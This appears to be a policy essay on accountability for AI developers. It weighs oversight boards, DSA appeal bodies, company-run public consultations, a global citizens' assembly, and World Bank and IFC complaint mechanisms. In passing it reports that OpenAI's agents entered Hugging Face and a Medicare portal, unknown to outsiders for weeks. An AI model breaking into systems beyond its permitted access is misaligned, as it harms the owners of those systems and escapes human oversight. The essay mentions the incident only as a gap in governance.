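Abiri argues that court-like procedures can justify how a company moderates posts but not the extent of its power over public debate. The same limit applies to AI, because a developer could handle every complaint about a closed account perfectly and still decide alone which models to release.

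### The proposal for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want developers to create oversight bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. They set three conditions for these bodies. Members must be independent and come from many countries. They must apply standards that the company can't change whenever it is convenient, such as human rights law or the company's own prior commitments. The public must be able to see what the bodies decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

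Irrevocable funding and fixed terms would protect the members, and nobody could remove them without good cause. Some of their rulings would bind the company and others would only be advice, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

They credit Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board, but complain that the Trust's governing agreement is not public. The Oversight Board is more transparent here because it publishes its charter and bylaws.

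Yoshino and Lemos belong to the Board they recommend, and the Board wants more work. By late July no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Board still tested ten AI models and found them more likely to discourage protests against governments that restrict speech than against those that permit it. But it had no formal means of making the developers respond.

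Members of Meta's Oversight Board continued to press for independent oversight of AI. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her experience as a member to assess what AI oversight would require. In October 2026, the Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*. No frontier developer appears to have publicly accepted the idea.

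Yoshino told Frazier and Klonick that other platforms had turned the Board down because they saw it as controlled by Meta, didn't want a competitor to get the credit, and could read its rulings for free. He would now prefer a body funded by several companies from the start, but not a single body with power over the whole industry. He also expects AI companies to wait for a crisis, as Facebook did. The break-in at Hugging Face might have been that crisis, but Anthropic and OpenAI responded in September by promising to embed outside evaluators, who can warn a company but don't hear complaints from the public.

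### Closed accounts and refused access

Some complaints about AI companies are much like those of Meta's users. Suppose Anthropic refuses a Bulgarian hospital engineer access to its strongest cyber functions because it has confused her employer with another firm. Yoshino and Lemos's model would suit her well because she knows the decision concerns her, most of the evidence is in her application, and a reviewer can correct the mistake by granting access.

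A mistake in her favour could be harder to correct than a mistake about a Facebook post, so the reviewers would need security expertise and could start by granting limited access. They would also have to work within the law, so no private board could have restored the access that foreigners lost under the American order of June 2026, which gave them no right of appeal.

OpenAI and Anthropic let customers ask them to reopen a closed account, but the company's own staff decide. No frontier developer appears to send such requests to an outside body. EU law is stricter for social media. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must run a free complaints system and may not let software alone decide the outcome. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform pays most of the cost and must cooperate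 in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the ruling.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles far more cases than the Oversight Board. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the 12 months to March 2026, and over half were eligible. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This suggests that platforms' internal reviews miss many errors. It doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

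Appeals Centre Europe has had difficulty getting evidence from platforms. In most disputes over suspended accounts, the platforms were "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content. YouTube had supplied none by the end of August 2025, so the Centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

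These rules apply to services that publish their users' material. They usually wouldn't cover a chatbot that answers one person in private, so the engineer couldn't use them against Anthropic. Extending them to AI accounts would be a modest reform because the procedures and dispute bodies already exist.

### Why a release is harder to appeal

A release, or a decision to weaken a safety threshold, affects people who have never applied for anything.

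| | Closed account or refused access | Release or weaker threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The customer | Possibly billions of people |
| Evidence | An application, or a record of how the customer used the model | Confidential tests, and perhaps the model itself |
| Timing | A wait mainly hurts the customer | Harm may spread during the wait |
| Remedy | Restore or grant access | Restrict or withdraw the model, but not undo what attackers have done |

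If only customers could complain to a board, the Bulgarian patient could not bring a complaint about GPT-6 Astra, but if everyone could, the board might receive a million complaints about the same release. It could reduce them to a handful by accepting complaints from organisations, such as a federation of Bulgarian hospitals or an association of Kenyan payment firms. The World Bank's Inspection Panel already hears groups of people who say a project has harmed them, and the Digital Services Act lets users appoint an organisation to complain for them. A board would have to help poorer groups with translation and expert advice, or most complaints would come from organisations in rich countries.

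Appellants would find it harder to get evidence than standing. Anyone can read a disputed Facebook post, but a developer's cyber tests are confidential, and a federation of hospitals would hardly know what to ask for. The board would need its own technical staff, or evaluators with access to the company. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that the American government secure such access for outside evaluators, because the public rarely gets a full account when something goes wrong. The board could also rule against developers that withheld evidence, giving them a reason to cooperate.

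A board for AI developers would also need a standard to judge decisions against. Human rights law offers much guidance on speech but doesn't specify how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable. Yoshino and Lemos would let a board enforce a developer's own commitments, which would work as long as those commitments stayed in place. Until February, a board could have enforced Anthropic's pledge to pause, but the company withdrew it that month. The board would therefore also need the power to review changes to the standard.

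Even with good evidence and a clear standard, the board might act too late. Suppose it had accepted a complaint about Astra on the day of release, 3 September, and ruled within 30 days. If OpenAI then had the 60 days that Meta gets to answer a recommendation, its answer would have been due on 2 December, when customers would already have had the model for about three months. A binding order could take effect sooner, but an attacker could do harm within a month.

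The available remedies also get worse with time. A shutdown hurts customers more the longer they have relied on a model, as it did when Anthropic took down Fable 5. The board might prefer to block a single function or require stricter vetting instead. If a hospital had already suffered an attack, the board could order compensation, provided there was proof that the model had helped with the attack.

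### Review before release

In other industries, someone outside the company reviews safety decisions first. Fortune (2026) published the argument that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem can fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. A similar system for AI could give a board the safety file two weeks before a release, let registered organisations comment on a summary, and let the board order one short delay if it found a serious gap.

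Whether a hold is justified depends mainly on how often the review catches a real problem. For example, a hypothetical release might bring 1 unit of benefit a day and have a 2% chance of causing 2,000 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 40. A ten-day hold would forgo 10 units of benefit, so it would be justified if the review prevented more than a quarter of the expected harm. If the chance of harm were 0.2%, the expected harm would be 4, and even a perfect review would not justify the delay. A board should therefore be able to stop a model like Astra, but it should not hold up a slightly better writing assistant.

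Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and delaying a release may also delay some protection. For example, hospitals that want to use a new model to find flaws in their software would have to wait. Competitors might also file complaints to slow a developer down. A fixed deadline would limit the damage, and so would a rule that the release goes ahead unless the board gives written reasons to stop it.

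Review before a decision takes effect makes even more sense when a developer rewrites its safety policy, as Anthropic did in February. No customers are waiting for the change, so allowing a month for objections would do little harm.

Someone would still have to choose and pay the reviewers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the conflict of interest when developers pick their own auditors, and proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. That could make the assessments more honest, but an insurer answers to its shareholders and has a financial reason to consider foreign victims only if they can claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes possible support in Washington for a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation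 that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could make membership compulsory, which would solve Yoshino's problem of companies refusing to join.

Neither appeals nor a review before release would have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Those agents were not on sale, and for weeks nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to complain about.

### People who are not customers

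The Oversight Board sometimes protects people who have no dealings with Meta. In a recent ruling listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board ordered the removal of a faked video of a British politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. The refugees did not need Facebook accounts to benefit, but an account holder or Meta itself had to bring the case.

The Digital Services Act goes further by letting anyone in the EU report illegal content to a platform and then challenge the platform's response, even if they are not a customer. Few people seem to use this right well. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists 153 such appeals. Of these, 144 were invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision, and only one succeeded.

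If thieves used an AI model to steal the Bulgarian patient's medical records and posted them on Facebook, she could report the post, complain if Meta left it up, and then take the dispute to an independent body. None of these steps would let her request a review of the model's release. If Meta removed a holiday photo that the Kenyan shopkeeper had posted on Facebook, he could ask the 20-member Oversight Board to reconsider, but he has nowhere to appeal when OpenAI releases a model that could help someone break into the software that handles his payments.

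## Public deliberations run by AI companies

The Oversight Board hears complaints about decisions that Meta has already made. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted members of the public, including some in Kenya and India, before making decisions. These consultations could give people in such countries an influence over AI that appeals don't give them. So far, though, the companies have mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, and they have remained free to ignore the answers.

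### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. Anthropic staff wrote the early versions. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what the American public would write.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 adults chosen to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because others had submitted off-topic statements in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but don't debate face to face. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

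Moderators cut the statements to 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with scored 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). The organisers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement scoring 0.72 would have narrowly missed it. A statement that 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with would have scored only 0.39, even though more than three-quarters of all participants agreed with it.

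The formula stops a majority from overruling a minority, but it also discards anything controversial. For example, participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the public constitution doesn't mention it. People voting on whether to release a dangerous but useful model would probably be divided too.

Anthropic trained two small test models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by the company. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, reports that the two documents shared about half their ideas, and that the public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well at language and mathematics. The model trained on the public constitution was slightly less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, the only clear difference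 Anthropic found between the models.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it released. But in January 2026 the company published a new constitution that a small internal team had written with help from Claude and a few outside experts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises this in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She notes that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, which showed how many people Anthropic could reach. Those interviews were only with customers, so they did not include the Bulgarian patient, and they asked how people used Claude and what they hoped for from it without involving them in any deliberation.

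### OpenAI's grants and its survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's first large effort, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams in 2023, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes of ways to consult the public. According to a critical essay by the Odyssean Institute, a research organisation, the teams' approaches ranged from deliberative polls to having community members probe a model for faults. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

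OpenAI later consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a follow-up exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and Japan. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

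Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

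A researcher and an AI system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company admits that it never asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. Participants also judged each answer without discussing it with anyone, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a deliberation.

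### Meta's forums and the other companies

Meta came closer to real deliberation in 2022, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on a forum about bullying in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed the subject online in small groups.

Meta then held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, on topics including what chatbots should tell users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long they should keep data. Stanford's researchers published results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Landemore says each forum had more than 1,000 participants, but Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* gives a total of 1,500 people from six countries for what seem to be the same two forums. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment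 is very real", but Meta committed to consulting participants and did not promise to follow their recommendations.

In November 2025 Stanford held a joint forum for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India read briefing materials checked for balance by outside organisations, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses if, for example, the agent needed a person's approval before completing an action. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

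### Did participants ever get a safety decision?

None of these exercises appears to have let the public decide whether a company should release a model, how much risk it should accept or when it should pause. The closest was a pilot that OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in June 2023, in which Americans ranked the AI risks that worried them most. The organisers expected the list to inform "model evaluations and release criteria", according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. Even if it did, a ranking of risks would not determine how much of each risk is acceptable. The Odyssean Institute complains that OpenAI's experiments remained disconnected from the company's main release decisions.

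Participants sometimes raised safety questions themselves. In Anthropic's exercise, one participant proposed keeping AI from people with a criminal record and limiting its use for illegal activities. The proposal concerned who gets access, one of the most important safety decisions a developer makes. The moderators removed it, along with statements that asked for technically impossible things or concerned what the product could do. Anthropic published the example and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with its removal.

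OpenAI more deliberately reserved safety questions for its own staff. Its reviewers weighed participants' preferences against the company's safety policy and against dangers the survey could not show, such as the manipulation that a permissive rule might allow on a huge scale. This was reasonable, since someone who ranks four answers to one request cannot estimate the effects of a million such answers. But OpenAI could have explained these dangers to the participants and asked for their views.

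A rule about a model's behaviour can also be a safety decision. When OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced security work, for example, it also changed the risk to hospitals. A panel that can discuss how a chatbot should talk about conspiracy theories could probably discuss this kind of rule too, if it got a fair summary of the tests.

### How much authority changed hands

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, devised the Democracy Levels to measure how much power an organisation has given to a public process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The last column applies each level to an imaginary decision about a model like Astra.

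| Level | What the public process does | What it could mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | OpenAI decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | OpenAI reads a panel's views on cyber risk, then decides |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | A panel writes the release conditions, and OpenAI can reject them only in the way it announced |
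| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The conditions stand unless they are illegal or impossible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and binds the company | A panel meets whenever a model reaches the "Critical" level |
| L5 | Also controls when and how the public decides | Public bodies can change what triggers a panel |

The company exercises all rank near the bottom of this scale. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at L1 and say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably belongs there too. The other grades below are based on their definitions.

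| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Arguably L1 |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten funded teams | Ways to consult the public | L1 at most |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023–24 | Probably more than 1,000 each time | Chatbots and agents | L1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Answers to sensitive requests | L1 |
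| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | AI agents | L1 |

OpenAI's 2025 exercise could have reached L2 if the company had announced in advance the grounds on which its reviewers might reject a change. This would have required very little of the company, and it would have given some substance to the claim in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* that collective alignment helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

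Meta's Oversight Board scores higher, at L4, for its rulings on individual posts, but its policy advice scores only L1, and its members aren't a statistically representative sample of the public. A high level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were badly informed or unrepresentative, or if someone had manipulated the process.

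They also suggest that the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders, those outsiders can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of asking people. One of their examples is the safety threshold that a model must meet before release. The Bulgarian patient can't opt out of her hospital's software, so a decision like the one on Astra meets at least the first two conditions. A decision about the tone in which Claude answers a greeting meets neither, yet companies have been much more willing to consult the public about decisions of that kind.

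### A global assembly, but not yet on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. In 2021 a global assembly of 100 people met to discuss the climate and wrote a declaration that its organisers presented at a UN climate conference. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* ("How to govern AIs", 2026) concedes that the declaration had no effect and blames politicians.

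Campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with support from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. Its 105 members began work on 17 January 2026, but their subject was food and climate change, as *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports. They had finished their international sessions by late March, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

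No equivalent assembly on AI appears to have met by autumn 2026. Connected by Data, a non-profit, had been collecting designs for one since at least 2024. On 6 July 2026, it and several partners published a white paper calling for a "citizens' track" in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva that day (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). The dialogue includes consultation but no assembly chosen by lottery. In September, the Citizens' Track on AI was still a campaign, and its supporters were working out how local assemblies might run.

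Landemore proposes a faster start, with three stages. First, AI models would interview huge numbers of people through services such as ChatGPT and draft a statement of what the world wants from AI. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. If there was time, national assemblies, referendums and a final global assembly would follow. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

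The obvious difficulty with the first stage is that developers would be using their own products to run a consultation about themselves. Landemore also acknowledges that the models might distort the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

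In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, made a more ambitious proposal. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of developers and governments, on how fast AI should advance. They think developers and countries would mostly prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will carry on. To trust one another, they would all need a way to verify what the others were doing and a witness all sides believed. Randomly chosen citizens might be more believable than evaluators invited by a developer, but they couldn't read training logs, so they would depend on those evaluators for the facts. Still, the pace of development is a real safety decision, and nobody has yet put it to such an assembly.

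### A thousand seats by lottery

If the organisers of an AI assembly drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, the expected number from India would be 178. The UN's 2024 projections put India's 2026 population at 1,477 million, out of 8,301 million worldwide.

| Country | Population in 2026 (millions) | Share of the world | Expected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.8% | 178 |
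| China | 1,413 | 17.0% | 170 |
| United States | 349 | 4.2% | 42 |
| Nigeria | 242 | 2.9% | 29 |
| All other countries | 4,820 | 58.1% | 581 |

The United States would have 42 seats on average, compared with about a third of the places in OpenAI's 2025 survey. A lottery would usually give Americans between 30 and 54 seats, unless the organisers fixed each country's number first. Kenya could expect about seven seats and Bulgaria 0.8, so there would be roughly a 45% chance of having no Bulgarian. The assembly could estimate world opinion to within about three percentage points, but its 29 Nigerians would be too few to show much about what Nigerians think.

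Language would be the first practical problem. OpenAI avoided it by requiring participants to speak English, but that rule would exclude most of the world's people. Even the 178 Indians would not all share a language, and interpreters would have to explain terms such as "cyber capability" to people who had never needed them. Mixed groups would need interpretation throughout. Grouping participants by language would avoid this, but they would then mostly hear from people in their own region.

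Internet access is another difficulty. About a quarter of the world's people were offline in 2025, according to the UN's telecommunications agency, so around 250 of the 1,000 would need a connection, a device and probably some training. Anthropic's screening questions would have excluded most of them for knowing too little about AI. An assembly that left them out would favour people who already benefit from the technology.

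Money can't make up for a lack of political freedom. A Chinese participant who wanted Chinese developers to stop training a model might be afraid to say so, and Beijing could forbid the organisers to recruit there. If they went ahead without China, India's expected seats would rise to 214 and America's to 51, but the assembly would exclude a sixth of humanity and one of the two countries that matter most for AI. Secret ballots would help people vote honestly, but participants would still have to speak in front of one another.

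### What panels can add

Stanford's 2025 forum provides the best evidence that ordinary people can deal with questions like these. Participants worked out which safeguards would make risky uses of AI agents acceptable, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the agents, and a release panel would have to think in roughly the same way. Anthropic's exercise is weaker evidence because it gave participants little to learn from. The Odyssean Institute points to vague suggestions such as "AI should be more convenient" and blames them on the organisers' failure to explain what a language model can do.

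Developers can also include people from other countries in their panels without a treaty or waiting for those people's governments. OpenAI, for example, consulted people in Kenya, whose parliament has very little power over the company. Whether affected people are owed a say is a separate question.

Public deliberation is also much faster than a treaty, but too slow for a crisis. The food assembly took about two months to finish its international sessions, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the American order of June 2026. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, within which officials would act quickly in an emergency, and that another assembly could judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Similarly, a panel could decide in spring what safeguards a developer would need for a model with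 Astra's abilities in September.

### Whose questions, and whose assembly?

The charge that these exercises are only market research has a good deal of truth. The companies chose the questions and could drop any answer they disliked. OpenAI selected the requests that people ranked, and the Industry-Wide Forum discussed questions that the AI industry was already considering. Participants could not switch the discussion to another topic, such as release thresholds. Meta may well have learned something useful about what its users want, but a company has commercial reasons to find that out anyway.

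Taiwan's government ran a more independent assembly in 2024. Tang recalls that it texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what the country should do about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. It then chose 447 people to discuss the answers in groups of ten. The government had its own interests too, but it wasn't selling the advertisements. Voters could also remove it if it ignored the results, a power that OpenAI's participants in Kenya don't have over the company.

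Ovadya and colleagues answer that waiting for governments alone would be a mistake, because companies can act faster and some governments are undemocratic. They think companies could test these methods before governments adopt them. That is a fair argument for experiments, but Anthropic ran a promising experiment in 2023 and still wrote its 2026 constitution mostly by itself.

Even an independent assembly would have weak links to people who didn't take part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary panels and more to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A party or a trade union can keep pressing a demand for years and punish leaders who break their promises. The 503 people in Stanford's forum went home afterwards, and they would find it hard to organise a campaign if Microsoft ignored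 them. Most Indians presumably never heard that anyone had consulted a sample of them.

Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, hopes that consulting the public will rebuild trust in AI companies and the American government. But he also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the companies or the government to set limits on AI. That finding supports a stronger regulator at least as well as it supports a public panel.

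A developer could address several of these objections at its next major release without giving up the final decision. It could pay an outside body to choose the participants and let them add questions. It could also give them a summary of the dangerous tests, ask what safeguards they would require, and promise to publish its reasons if it did something else. Campaigners, journalists and regulators in any country could then use the panel's answer to challenge the developer. The Bulgarian patient would probably not be on the panel, but she could compare what its members asked for with what the company did.

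## How the World Bank and the UN answer to affected people

The companies that consulted panels of citizens could ignore the answers, because the panels had no power over them. Voters in democracies have a little indirect influence over the World Bank and the United Nations, because states created both by treaty and governments still appoint the people who oversee them. But that influence did little to help villagers in Tanzania and cholera victims in Haiti when they wanted these organisations to answer for harm.

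### Complaints to the Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads, dams and schools, and some of these have hurt people living nearby. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) traces the Bank's Inspection Panel to the protest movement against dams on the Narmada river in India. The Bank's Board, which represents its member states, created the Panel in September 1993, when no other development bank had anything like it.

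Any two people in the country where a project is located can complain if they believe that it has harmed them or is likely to, according to the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025). They can complain before the Bank approves the project, so the Kenyan shopkeeper and one other could object to a payment system the Bank was still considering if they thought it would ruin them. They may write in their own language and ask the Panel to keep their names from the Bank, but someone must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff.

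The Panel has three members of different nationalities. They serve a single five-year term and can't work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no career there to protect. They investigate whether the Bank seriously broke its own policies and whether this caused the harm, but they don't investigate the borrowing government, even if its officials did the damage.

The Panel sends its findings to the Board. The complainants get a table of the findings and can read the full report at the Bank's local office on two consecutive working days. They have to sign a confidentiality agreement first and may not copy or photograph anything. The report becomes public within two weeks of the Board's meeting about it.

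The Panel can't delay or stop a project or order compensation. The Bank's management writes a plan to deal with the findings, and the Board decides whether to approve it. If the Panel sees irreversible harm coming, it can only warn the Board and senior managers. It also can't open a case on its own initiative. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls this a significant gap because people in repressive countries may be too frightened to complain.

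Even an investigation that meets its deadlines is slow. The stages before it can take 97 working days. The Panel then has six weeks to publish a plan and aims to finish within six months of publishing it. If someone had complained under these rules on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the report would have been due around the end of August 2027.

### A national park in Tanzania

In 2017 the Bank approved a $150 million credit to develop tourism in southern Tanzania, including Ruaha National Park. The project supported the agency that runs the park and supplied equipment its rangers used on patrol. In June 2023 two local people complained confidentially to the Bank's Inspection Panel because they feared retaliation. According to the Panel's *Board Discusses Panel's Investigation Report on Tanzania REGROW Project*, they said that rangers had used excessive force and seized cattle, and that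 about 21,000 people in five villages were facing eviction.

The Bank's management replied that it had followed all its policies and that the alleged abuses had nothing to do with the project. Ten months later, during the investigation, it took back much of this reply. The Inspection Panel's *Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2024) describes the errors management corrected. Management now accepted that helping the rangers enforce the law had made violent confrontations more likely, and that it had never had a clear basis for assuming the villages would be left alone.

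The Panel also made a mistake, or was at least too cautious. It first declined to investigate the evictions because the government had not yet redrawn the park's boundary. It took them up in May 2024, after the villagers complained again.

In September 2024 the Panel reported that the Bank had broken its policies on resettlement, project financing and environmental assessment, and that these breaches had contributed to the harm. Management took 165 days to produce an action plan, although the current rules allow six weeks. The Board approved the plan on 1 April 2025, 651 days after the first complaint.

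The World Bank's *First Progress Report on the Implementation of Management's Action Plan* (2026) explains that Tanzania had already cancelled the project in November 2024, and that the Bank had lost its legal basis for making the government follow the Bank's resettlement rules. The government says it has no plans to move the villages in the foreseeable future, but local media reported that the president told an election rally in September 2025 that they would have to move.

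The main new help for the villages inside the park was a $2.8 million grant shared among 45 villages, or about $62,000 each. A separate $100 million programme covers much of Tanzania but not protected areas. The Bank declared its action plan complete in February 2026, although it had paid out only 41% of the grant by October 2025. The affected communities had rejected the plan and asked for reparations and the park's old boundaries, according to Witness Radio. Their adviser, an American campaign group called the Oakland Institute, thinks the problem extends far beyond five villages. Its *Accountability Now* (2025) counts more than 84,000 people in at least 28 villages who were affected by the park's expansion without being consulted or compensated.

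In Bovens's terms, the villagers did well in the first two stages of accountability but badly in the third. Two people whose names the Bank did not know got it to withdraw an official denial, which no outsider has the right to attempt with a frontier developer. But the villagers could not get a remedy they considered adequate. Their formal representative at the Bank was no help either, because the Board member for Tanzania represents its government, and the villagers' dispute was largely with that government.

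### A board that overruled its watchdog

The Bank accepted the findings in the Tanzanian case. But in June 2026 the board of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, rejected a finding by its own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO).

The case began in 2022 with a complaint on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from lenders that IFC financed. IFC's management at one point tried to stop the watchdog's investigation. The watchdog found that IFC had harmed borrowers by not following its own policies when it vetted and supervised the lenders, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026).

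Management answered that the policies in question did not apply to microfinance, and the board agreed. The board promised the 18 complainants help restructuring their loans, but declared that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). The watchdog's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation the next day. On 6 July the board told the watchdog to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and take no new ones, according to CAO (2026).

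The board should have clarified the policy before the investigation, or afterwards for future cases. It has some claim to know what IFC's policies cover, because it approves them, and a watchdog that could stretch them indefinitely would be making policy itself. But by accepting management's reading in a case against management, and then ruling out similar complaints, the board made it hard for any borrower to believe that the rules would apply when they were inconvenient. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) calls this a "coup". That is somewhat exaggerated, because the board used powers it has always had, but the fact that it has always had them is more worrying.

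The Bank is now merging the Inspection Panel with this watchdog and a dispute resolution service. In June it promised that the merger would not weaken existing protections or affect pending cases (World Bank, 2026). The suspension four weeks later was formally a separate decision, though that may not have mattered to the Cambodian borrowers. In November the boards appointed Um Woo-chong, formerly of the Asian Development Bank, to lead the merged body from January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Ex-ADB official Um Woo-chong named World Bank Group vice president* (2026)). He will report to the boards and not to management, but this would not have helped in the Cambodian case.

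### Jam v. International Finance Corporation

In 2015, local fishermen and farmers from the Indian state of Gujarat sued IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They said that a coal-fired power station, for which IFC had lent $450 million, had polluted the air and water and ruined their livelihoods. IFC's watchdog had already criticised IFC's supervision of the project. The lower courts ruled that IFC was immune and dismissed the case, according to Ballotpedia's *Jam v. Int'l Finance Corp*.

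The dispute was about one phrase in an American law of 1945, which gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over some of their commercial activities. IFC argued that it had kept the older, broader immunity. In February 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that international organisations have the same immunity that foreign governments have now (SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*). Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, write that this reversed decades of precedent.

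The villagers still lost their case. In 2020 the trial court decided that their claim was essentially about a power station in India, not commercial activity in the United States, even though IFC had approved the loan in Washington. An appeal court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. Its earlier judgment had removed one obstacle to suing international organisations, but a large one remains, at least for people harmed outside the United States.

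The Supreme Court's ruling did not help people who want to sue the UN. The Court noted that an organisation's founding documents can give it more protection than the 1945 law does, and the UN's own treaty makes it immune from all lawsuits unless it agrees to be sued.

### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, nine months after a devastating earthquake. It came from a UN peacekeeping camp, where sewage from a contingent recently arrived from Nepal had entered a tributary of the country's main river. The disease killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill. UN-appointed experts wrote in 2013 that the peacekeepers were most likely the source.

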